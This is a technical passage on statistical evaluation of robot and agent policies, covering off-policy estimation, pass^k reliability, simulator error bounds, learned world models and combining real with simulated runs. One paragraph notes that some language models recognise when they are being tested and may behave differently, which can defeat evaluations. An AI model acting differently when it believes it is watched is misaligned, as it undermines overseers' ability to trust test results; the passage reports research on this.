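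Long runs cause a different problem because the weights vary more with each step. Their average is always 1, but in this example their average square grows by a factor of 0.9²/0.5 + 0.1²/0.5 = 1.64 per step, reaching 2.7 after two steps and about 19,800 after 20. Researchers call this exponential growth the "curse of horizon". Few records are useful after 20 steps, because the new policy goes right at least 16 times in 96% of its runs, while only 0.6% of the recorded runs do. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) shows that the curse occurs even in very simple problems, and that no method can avoid it in general in large state spaces without further assumptions.

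Several remedies can reduce the variance. One is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that this introduces a bias but often makes the estimate much more stable. Another remedy is to weight each reward only by the decisions made before it. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that, surprisingly, this does not always reduce the variance.

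*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) developed a more radical change, which replaces the weight of the whole run with a ratio of how often the two policies visit each state. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2019) proved that, for a finite number of states, the error of such an estimator grows only polynomially with the horizon. With this approach, the engineer must estimate the visit frequencies from the records, which is hard when there are many states.

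Before replacing a working policy, an engineer usually wants a lower limit on the new one's reward. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) calls this high-confidence off-policy evaluation. The empirical Bernstein bound can give this limit when applied to the weighted returns instead of the ordinary ones. With 10,000 recorded runs in the proportions above, the one-sided 95% limit is 0.648, well above the earlier policy's 0.35. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses such limits to decide when to deploy a new policy.

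For 20 steps with the same action probabilities, this approach no longer gives a useful bound. The bound contains a term proportional to the largest possible weighted return, which is now 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000. Even with 10,000 records, that term alone is about 110, while the success rate cannot exceed 1. *Bootstrapping with Models* proposes learning a model of the environment from the records and bootstrapping its predictions. In the experiments, the method needed far less data, but its bounds are approximate.

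### Trials on real robots

When no simulator is available but trials are safe, the engineer can run the policy on the robot itself. The same statistical methods apply, and *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) adapts them to small numbers of trials.

One policy had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. It succeeded in 38 of 50 trials when none of the other objects on the table were red, but in only 4 of 50 when one of them was. The lower limits on its success rate, at 95% confidence, were 64.1% and 3.5%. A user who requires a 60% success rate could therefore accept the policy in the first setting but not in the second.

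The method's confidence limit is slightly tighter than Clopper-Pearson because the program adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes, which makes the confidence level exact instead of conservative. This randomness means that two engineers with identical results may report slightly different limits. For continuous scores, the method uses a one-sided band that is related to the DKW band but tighter.

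The guarantee requires independent trials under unchanged conditions, so Vincent and colleagues recommend fixing the number of trials and the rule for choosing start positions in advance. Even a sunset during testing can violate the assumption that conditions stay the same, and engineers can't easily guess which changes matter. In their simulations, changing a can's colour badly harmed one policy's performance, while changing a cube's colour hardly affected another's.

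Comparing two policies takes more trials, and the number depends heavily on how far apart their success rates are. Snyder and colleagues compared two checkpoints from one training run on folding a towel. The checkpoints' validation errors were fairly close (0.00161 and 0.00135), but they succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each. Three sequential tests, including the STEP test described earlier, would have detected the difference after 17 to 23 trials per policy. Two well-known robot models placed a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials each, and none of the tests detected a difference. If those were the true rates, a confident decision would take about 500 trials per policy.

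Success or failure is a coarse measure, since a robot that completes 90% of a task scores no better than one that never moves. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, therefore developed N-SCORE, which accepts any progress score between 0 and 1. The evidence for the new policy starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the program multiplies it by

1 + ξ · (new policy's score − old policy's score),

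where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the program chooses from earlier results. As with the confidence sequences described earlier, the engineer can check after every pair. If the evidence reaches 20, the test declares the new policy better, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. With ξ fixed at 0.5, eight pairs in a row in which only the new policy succeeds are enough.

On existing data from robots and simulators, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-length tests, and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that only count successes. But it compares policies by their average progress, so a policy that always stops after completing 80% of a task, and therefore never succeeds, would beat one that finishes the task 60% of the time and otherwise makes no progress.

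The number of pairs to compare grows quickly with the number of policies. Ten policies form 45 pairs, so dividing a 5% error probability equally leaves only 0.11% for each. When a pair is decided, *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reassigns its share of the error probability to the undecided pairs. It also directs new trials to the policies that are hardest to separate. A simulator can suggest which pairs will be easy to separate. If its predictions are wrong, the ranking takes more real trials, but the limit on the chance of any error still holds. AnyRank needed up to 50% fewer robot trials than earlier methods with such a guarantee.

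### Language-model agents and repeated attempts

An agent based on a language model may succeed at a task once and fail the next time, because its outputs are partly random. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Pass@k may matter to a user who can check the results and keep the best one, but pass^k is more relevant for an agent that issues refunds unsupervised.

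*WRIT* (2026) gives the usual estimate of pass^k. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate is C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of all groups of k attempts that contain only successes. With three successes in four attempts, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.5. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all tasks.

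For a single task with independent attempts, pass^k is p^k, where p is the probability of success. This formula does not work if p is an average over tasks. For example, two agents can both have a pass@1 of 60%. If one succeeds 60% of the time on every task, its pass^20 is about 0.004%. If the other always succeeds on 60% of tasks and never on the rest, its pass^20 is 60%.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. It reported both pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, and pass^20, the share of tasks solved on all 20 attempts. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on pass@1, with 58.3%, but second on pass^20, with 46.9%, just behind Claude Opus 5's 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra's failures must therefore have been concentrated in particular tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but only 17.6% on all 20 attempts.

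These pass^20 figures are probably somewhat too high, because the benchmark uses a plug-in estimate, which raises each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. A task with 19 successes in 20 attempts therefore counts as 0.36 instead of 0. GPT-5.2 scored 11.75% this way, although it succeeded in all 20 attempts on only 44 tasks, or 8.7%.

Other benchmarks show a similar gap. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), coding agents' pass@3 scores were two to three times as high as their pass^3 scores. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), only half of the 24 tasks that passed at least once passed every time.

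As with training seeds, repeating the same tasks does not show how the agent would do on new tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* therefore computes its intervals for pass@1 by resampling whole tasks, keeping all 20 outcomes for each. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) traces how uncertainty passes from attempts to tasks and scenarios.

Demonstrating high reliability on a single task also takes many attempts. By the zero-failure bound, 20 successes in 20 attempts show that p is at least 0.861, so the agent's chance of repeating that result could be as low as 0.861²⁰, or about 5%. Showing that this chance is at least 90% would take 569 attempts without a failure.

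METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, expresses reliability in terms of task length. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which its predicted success rate is 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter because success rates fall as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve, in which each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount. If that amount were 0.6 and the 50% horizon were 8 hours, the 80% horizon would be about 97 minutes. Extending the curve to 99% would give a horizon of less than two and a half minutes.

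A model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours succeeds on about half of its attempts at 8-hour tasks. It may succeed half the time on every such task, or always on half of them and never on the rest. Retrying after a failure is worthwhile only in the first case, so the horizon alone is not enough to predict whether a second attempt will succeed.

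## What a simulated confidence bound does not cover

Suppose an engineer simulates 18,445 runs and reports a success rate of 0.90 ± 0.01 at 95% confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, this is a sound claim about the simulator, but the customer wants to know how often the policy will succeed in use. Let J(world) be that rate, J(sim) the policy's true success rate in the simulator, and Ĵ the average of the simulated runs. The total error is then

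J(world) − Ĵ = [J(world) − J(sim)] + [J(sim) − Ĵ].

The ±0.01 limits only the second bracket. Four times as many runs would halve that limit and leave the first bracket exactly as it was. To conclude that the policy will succeed about 90% of the time in use, the engineer also has to assume that:

- the simulator's transitions match the world's
- the start states match
- the reward measures what matters
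- the runs are independent
- the policy is unchanged and acts in use as it does in tests.

### Small errors in the transitions

A simulator's transition probabilities are never exactly right. Let P be the world's probabilities and P̂ the simulator's. For a given state s, the mismatch under the policy π is

½ Σₛ′ |P(s, π(s), s′) − P̂(s, π(s), s′)|.

The simulator's mismatch in a state is the share of probability it assigns to the wrong next states. If a real robot slips with probability 0.10 and the simulated one with 0.08, the mismatch is 0.02. Let d be the largest mismatch in any state.

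Now imagine the world and the simulator running side by side from the same start. Their probabilities for the next state overlap by at least 1 − d, so it is possible to draw the two next states together in such a way that they are equal with probability at least 1 − d. As long as the two runs are in the same state, the argument applies again at the next step. They therefore stay identical for h steps with probability at least (1 − d)ʰ. Identical runs have the same return, and the returns of other runs differ by at most B, the width of the range of returns. Hence

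|J(world) − J(sim)| ≤ B · (1 − (1 − d)ʰ) ≤ B · h · d.

This is a form of the simulation lemma, which Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace to Kearns and Singh (2002). When the reward per step is between 0 and 1, the usual bound on the error is d · h(h − 1)/2, which grows with the square of the horizon h. Lobel and Parr show that this is far too loose for long runs. With d = 0.01 and h = 300, the usual bound is 448, although no return can exceed 300. Their bound is 205, and they give a two-state example in which the error equals that bound.

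Small errors in a simulator can outweigh the margin of error from sampling. Suppose a robot carries a tray for 300 steps, and its estimated success rate in simulation is 0.90 ± 0.01. On the real floor, each step also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a jolt that knocks the tray off, which the simulator leaves out. The real success rate is 0.90 · 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 0.67. The model error of 0.23 is 23 times the reported margin. Running 100 times as many simulations would shrink the margin to about ±0.001 but would not reduce the model error.

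The lemma guarantees a model error of at most 0.01 over 300 steps only if d is at most about 1 in 30,000. To rule out jolts at that rate with 95% confidence, the engineer needs about 89,400 real steps without a jolt, or 298 full runs. The same runs would have shown directly that jolts spoil fewer than 1% of runs, so checking the simulator takes as much real testing as checking the policy. The simulator check is worthwhile only if the engineer then tests many policies on the same floor.

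The lemma, however, describes the worst case, in which every wrong next state ruins the run. If the robot recovers from a slip within a few steps, an error in the simulator's slip probability hardly changes the simulated success rate. Engineers can also measure and reduce the mismatch between the simulator and the real robot. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, replayed a real arm's recorded actions in their simulator. With the real controller's settings, the simulated gripper missed a can of Coke. The researchers then adjusted the stiffness and damping of the joints until the simulated arm followed the recorded path, and it grasped the can.

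*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) takes Lobel and Parr's result to mean that sharper analysis will not help, and instead tries to improve how a simulator is trained. If some probabilities remain uncertain, the engineer can vary them, as Gros and colleagues did with the slippery Racetrack, and report the range of results. If the jolt rate is between 0 and 1 in 1,000, the results range from 0.67 to 0.90.

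### Different start states

Even a perfect simulator can give the wrong average success rate if its runs don't have the same mix of starting conditions as real runs. A policy might succeed in 98% of runs that start in good light and 58% of runs that start in poor light. If 20% of simulated runs start in poor light, the simulated success rate is 90%. If 60% of real runs do, the real success rate is only 74%.

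An engineer who knows how often each condition occurs in use can easily correct this by estimating the two rates separately and weighting them by those frequencies. The correction doesn't cover conditions that nobody thought to simulate, but a simulator makes it easy to try many. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a team at Google DeepMind used an image generator to edit the first camera picture of a scene, and a video model then predicted what the robot would see as it acted. For one policy, the simulation correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object to pick up would hurt performance most, a new background less, and extra toys on the table least.

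### A reward that leaves something out

The same team looked for unsafe behaviour. When told to close a laptop, the simulated robot did so without first moving a pair of scissors out of the way, which could have broken the screen. The real robot did the same when the team repeated the scene with real props. The simulation predicted this behaviour correctly, but a reward that checks only whether the laptop is closed would count the run as a success.

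An engineer can add a second property, such as "no object lies between the screen and the keyboard", and check the stored runs against it without simulating new ones. But someone has to think of the property, and the simulator has to represent whatever it refers to. If screens in the simulator cannot break, a direct estimate of how often they break will always be zero.

### Runs that share their luck

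Simulated runs are easy to make independent, but a programming mistake can make them dependent. If 20 computers share the work and start from the same random seed, they produce 20 copies of the same 922 runs. The error bound is then ±0.045 instead of ±0.01.

Real runs often share conditions too. Suppose 100 robots work in one warehouse, and glare makes all of them fail on one day in ten, while all of them succeed on the other days. Their expected success rate is still 0.90, since dependence does not change an average. But one day in ten has no successes, whereas if failures were independent, a day with fewer than 75 successes would be almost impossible. A claim about single days therefore requires simulating whole days in which all the robots face the same light.

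Trials on real robots need the same care because, as *Physical AI* notes, continuous operation can make them dependent on one another. For example, 20 successful trials on one clear day would show little about how the robot performs on days with glare.

### A policy that changes between test and use

The network tested in the simulator may not be the one that is deployed. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds simulated copies of real rooms from short videos. Before testing a policy there, it trains the policy for another 1,000 steps on a mixture of the policy's original data and simulated demonstrations. Without this step, the simulated scores matched reality too poorly to rank the policies. But a confidence bound computed after the extra training applies to the retrained network, not the original.

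The same network can also act differently in simulation because simulated images look different from real ones. Li and colleagues found that the policy Octo-Base never succeeded at one task when the simulated arm had its original colours, but succeeded in 29.3% of runs with one of their corrected versions. They then wrapped a real arm in gift paper and confirmed that Octo-Base was more sensitive to the arm's appearance than another policy, RT-1-X. Some language models can also recognise that they are being tested, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model for this reason. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same when they said they were being tested.

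Testing the exact network that will be used, with the same rule for choosing actions, avoids the problem of a changed network. The best way to check for differences between simulated and real behaviour is to run the policy in matching simulated and real scenes and compare the outcomes.

### How well simulated scores match real ones

Li and colleagues compared success in SIMPLER, their set of simulated robot tasks, with success on real robots. For six policies on three kinds of task, the average correlation between simulated and real success was 0.92, compared with 0.31 for a ranking by validation error. For each policy, they also found the largest difference in real success between it and any policy ranked in the wrong order relative to it. This difference averaged 5.6 percentage points for rankings by SIMPLER and 37.5 for rankings by validation error.

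Simulated success rates can be wrong even when they correlate highly with real ones. If three policies succeed in 30%, 60% and 90% of real runs and in 20%, 40% and 60% of simulated ones, the correlation is exactly 1, although the best policy's simulated rate is 30 points too low. Li and colleagues aimed to rank policies correctly rather than to match their real success rates. When they tested three policies on opening and closing drawers, real and simulated success still differed by 13.6 points after all their corrections to the images.

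Later simulators have also ranked policies well, at least on simple tasks. In the rooms reconstructed by Jain and colleagues, the correlation with real results averaged 0.90 over six scenes and was 0.81 in the worst. They also tried LIBERO, an older simulated benchmark with hand-built scenes, where nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95%, although some were good and others poor on the real robot. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 with results from 752 real picking tasks, and less certain results for opening and closing things.

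Tasks that need precise contact are harder to simulate. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) compared nine models in simulation and reality and found rank correlations of only 0.18 to 0.58. Hanging mugs and inserting tubes were among the tasks with the largest gaps between simulated and real results. As in the driving experiments, these correlations also depend on how widely the policies differ in quality. According to *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), robotics researchers have not widely adopted simulators as a reliable substitute for real tests.

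### Learned world models

A learned world model replaces the physics program with a network that predicts the next camera images from the robot's actions. Google DeepMind's video model, one example, ranked eight policies accurately when compared with more than 1,600 real trials, but its predicted success rates were too low. Its simulated runs lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

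Other world models err in the opposite direction. Scores in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) were slightly higher than in reality, and both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made the tasks too easy. In one example from *MiraBench* (2026), the real robot failed to lift a milk carton, but the model showed a clean lift. The paper suggests that the model had seen mostly successes in training and produced the usual outcome. Since the error can go either way, an engineer can't correct a new model's scores by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

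*DreamTrue* (2026) measured this optimism against a physics simulator instead of a real robot. According to the line it fitted to earlier models' predictions, a policy with a true success rate of 10% would appear to succeed in about 18% of runs. Its own model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, which is still about seven times the ±0.01 bound.

The highest correlation, 0.983 over six policies, comes from *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), but its world model received the actions that each policy had already taken in a real run. The test therefore left out how a policy acting inside the model would react to the model's mistakes. It also needed a real run for every simulated one, so it doesn't show that the model could replace real runs.

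*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the harder case, in which the policy responds to the model's predictions. Each run joined 20 to 30 predicted segments. Small errors grew from one segment to the next and could change the verdict on a policy, so a model that produced convincing short videos was not always a good evaluator. Some common measures of video quality were also misleading. Background steadiness, for example, is perfect in a video where nothing moves, and models that scored higher on it tended to predict outcomes worse.

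### Combining a few real runs with many simulated ones

A small number of real runs can correct the simulator's bias. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with prediction-powered inference. The engineer draws n scenes at random and runs the policy in each one twice, once in reality and once in simulation. The policy also runs in N further scenes in simulation only. The estimate of real performance is

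(average of the N simulated results) + (average of real − simulated over the n pairs).

The second term, called the rectifier, estimates the simulator's bias. If all scenes come from the same distribution, the simulated averages cancel in expectation, so the estimate is correct on average however inaccurate the simulator is.

Suppose 10,000 simulated runs have a success rate of 0.90. In 200 further scenes, the policy succeeds 182 times in simulation and 144 times in reality. The rectifier is the real success rate minus the simulated one in those 200 scenes, 0.72 − 0.91 = −0.19. Adding it to 0.90 gives an estimated real success rate of 0.71.

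The precision depends mainly on how much the paired differences vary. In the best case for these numbers, every real success is also a simulated one, so the difference is −1 in 38 scenes and 0 in the rest. Its variance is 0.154, compared with 0.202 for the real results alone. The approximate 95% margin shrinks from 6.2 to 5.5 percentage points, a reduction that would otherwise take about 59 extra real runs. If real and simulated results were unrelated, the differences would vary more than the real results, and adding the simulation would make the estimate less precise.

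To get a valid bound, the engineer can compute one interval for the rectifier and another for the simulated average, divide δ between them, and add the two intervals. As with paired comparisons of two policies, the correlation does not narrow an interval computed with Hoeffding's inequality. Badithela and colleagues use a method by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas that also holds for any number of runs but gives narrower intervals when the results vary little. They apply it to all the data at once, which is more efficient than adding two intervals.

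In one experiment, researchers took a policy that had learned to put a tomato on a plate and tested it with other objects in place of the tomato. With 60 real objects alone, the 90% interval for the policy's average score was 0.187 wide. Adding 700 simulated objects reduced the width to 0.16, and the researchers estimated that matching this with real trials alone would have taken over 25% more effort. The interval's guarantee assumes that the real and simulated objects come from the same distribution. This held only approximately, because the real objects were about 120 items, mostly toy kitchen goods, while the additional simulated ones came from an online collection.

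A small change to the test can remove the benefit of simulation. For another policy, the correlation between paired real and simulated results was 0.59 with four start positions. Without the hardest position, it fell to −0.05 and simulation no longer helped. Adding simulated runs cannot narrow the interval beyond the limit set by the rectifier's uncertainty.

Control variates are a close relative. The estimate is

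(real average) − c · (simulated average over the pairs − simulated average over all runs).

With c = 1, this is essentially the same correction as before. With the best c and many simulated runs, the variance is 1 − ρ² times that of the real runs alone, where ρ is the correlation between paired results. *Sim2Val* (2025) applied the method to a self-driving car, measuring its closest distance to other objects at intersections. The correlation was 0.995, and 138 real samples combined with simulation gave an estimate as precise as 807 real samples alone. Badithela and colleagues warn that with few real runs, the usual interval for this method may not reach its stated confidence. In their tests, its coverage could fall as they added simulated runs.

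In *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, Chen and Weng (2026) combine simulators with confidence sequences so that an engineer can check the bound after every real run. They illustrate the method with synthetic examples.

At a true success rate of 0.90, estimating real performance to within ±0.01 takes about 3,500 real runs without a simulator. With unlimited simulation and a correlation of 0.72, as in the tomato experiment, it still takes about 1,700.

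### What held-out loss can do without a simulator

A loss on recorded real decisions requires no model of the world, because the images come from real cameras and the recorded states followed from real physics. Off-policy evaluation has the same advantage, but it needs the earlier policy's action probabilities. Avoiding simulation matters most for tasks with soft objects, which Jain and colleagues say are still difficult to simulate.

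Held-out loss on real recordings can also reveal faults that do not appear in simulation. Suppose a programming error swaps red and blue in the real camera's images but not in the simulated ones. The policy's simulated success rate stays at 0.90, while its error on the real recordings rises sharply.

With discrete actions and a deterministic expert, a low loss can guarantee real performance. Suppose the expert succeeds in 95% of real runs, and the policy's log loss, summed over each of the expert's runs, averages 0.05. By the bound B · (1 − exp(−L)), the policy succeeds in at least 90% of real runs if it samples actions from its own probabilities, apart from sampling error in the two measured figures. The start states must still match and the policy must stay the same, but the engineer does not have to simulate anything.
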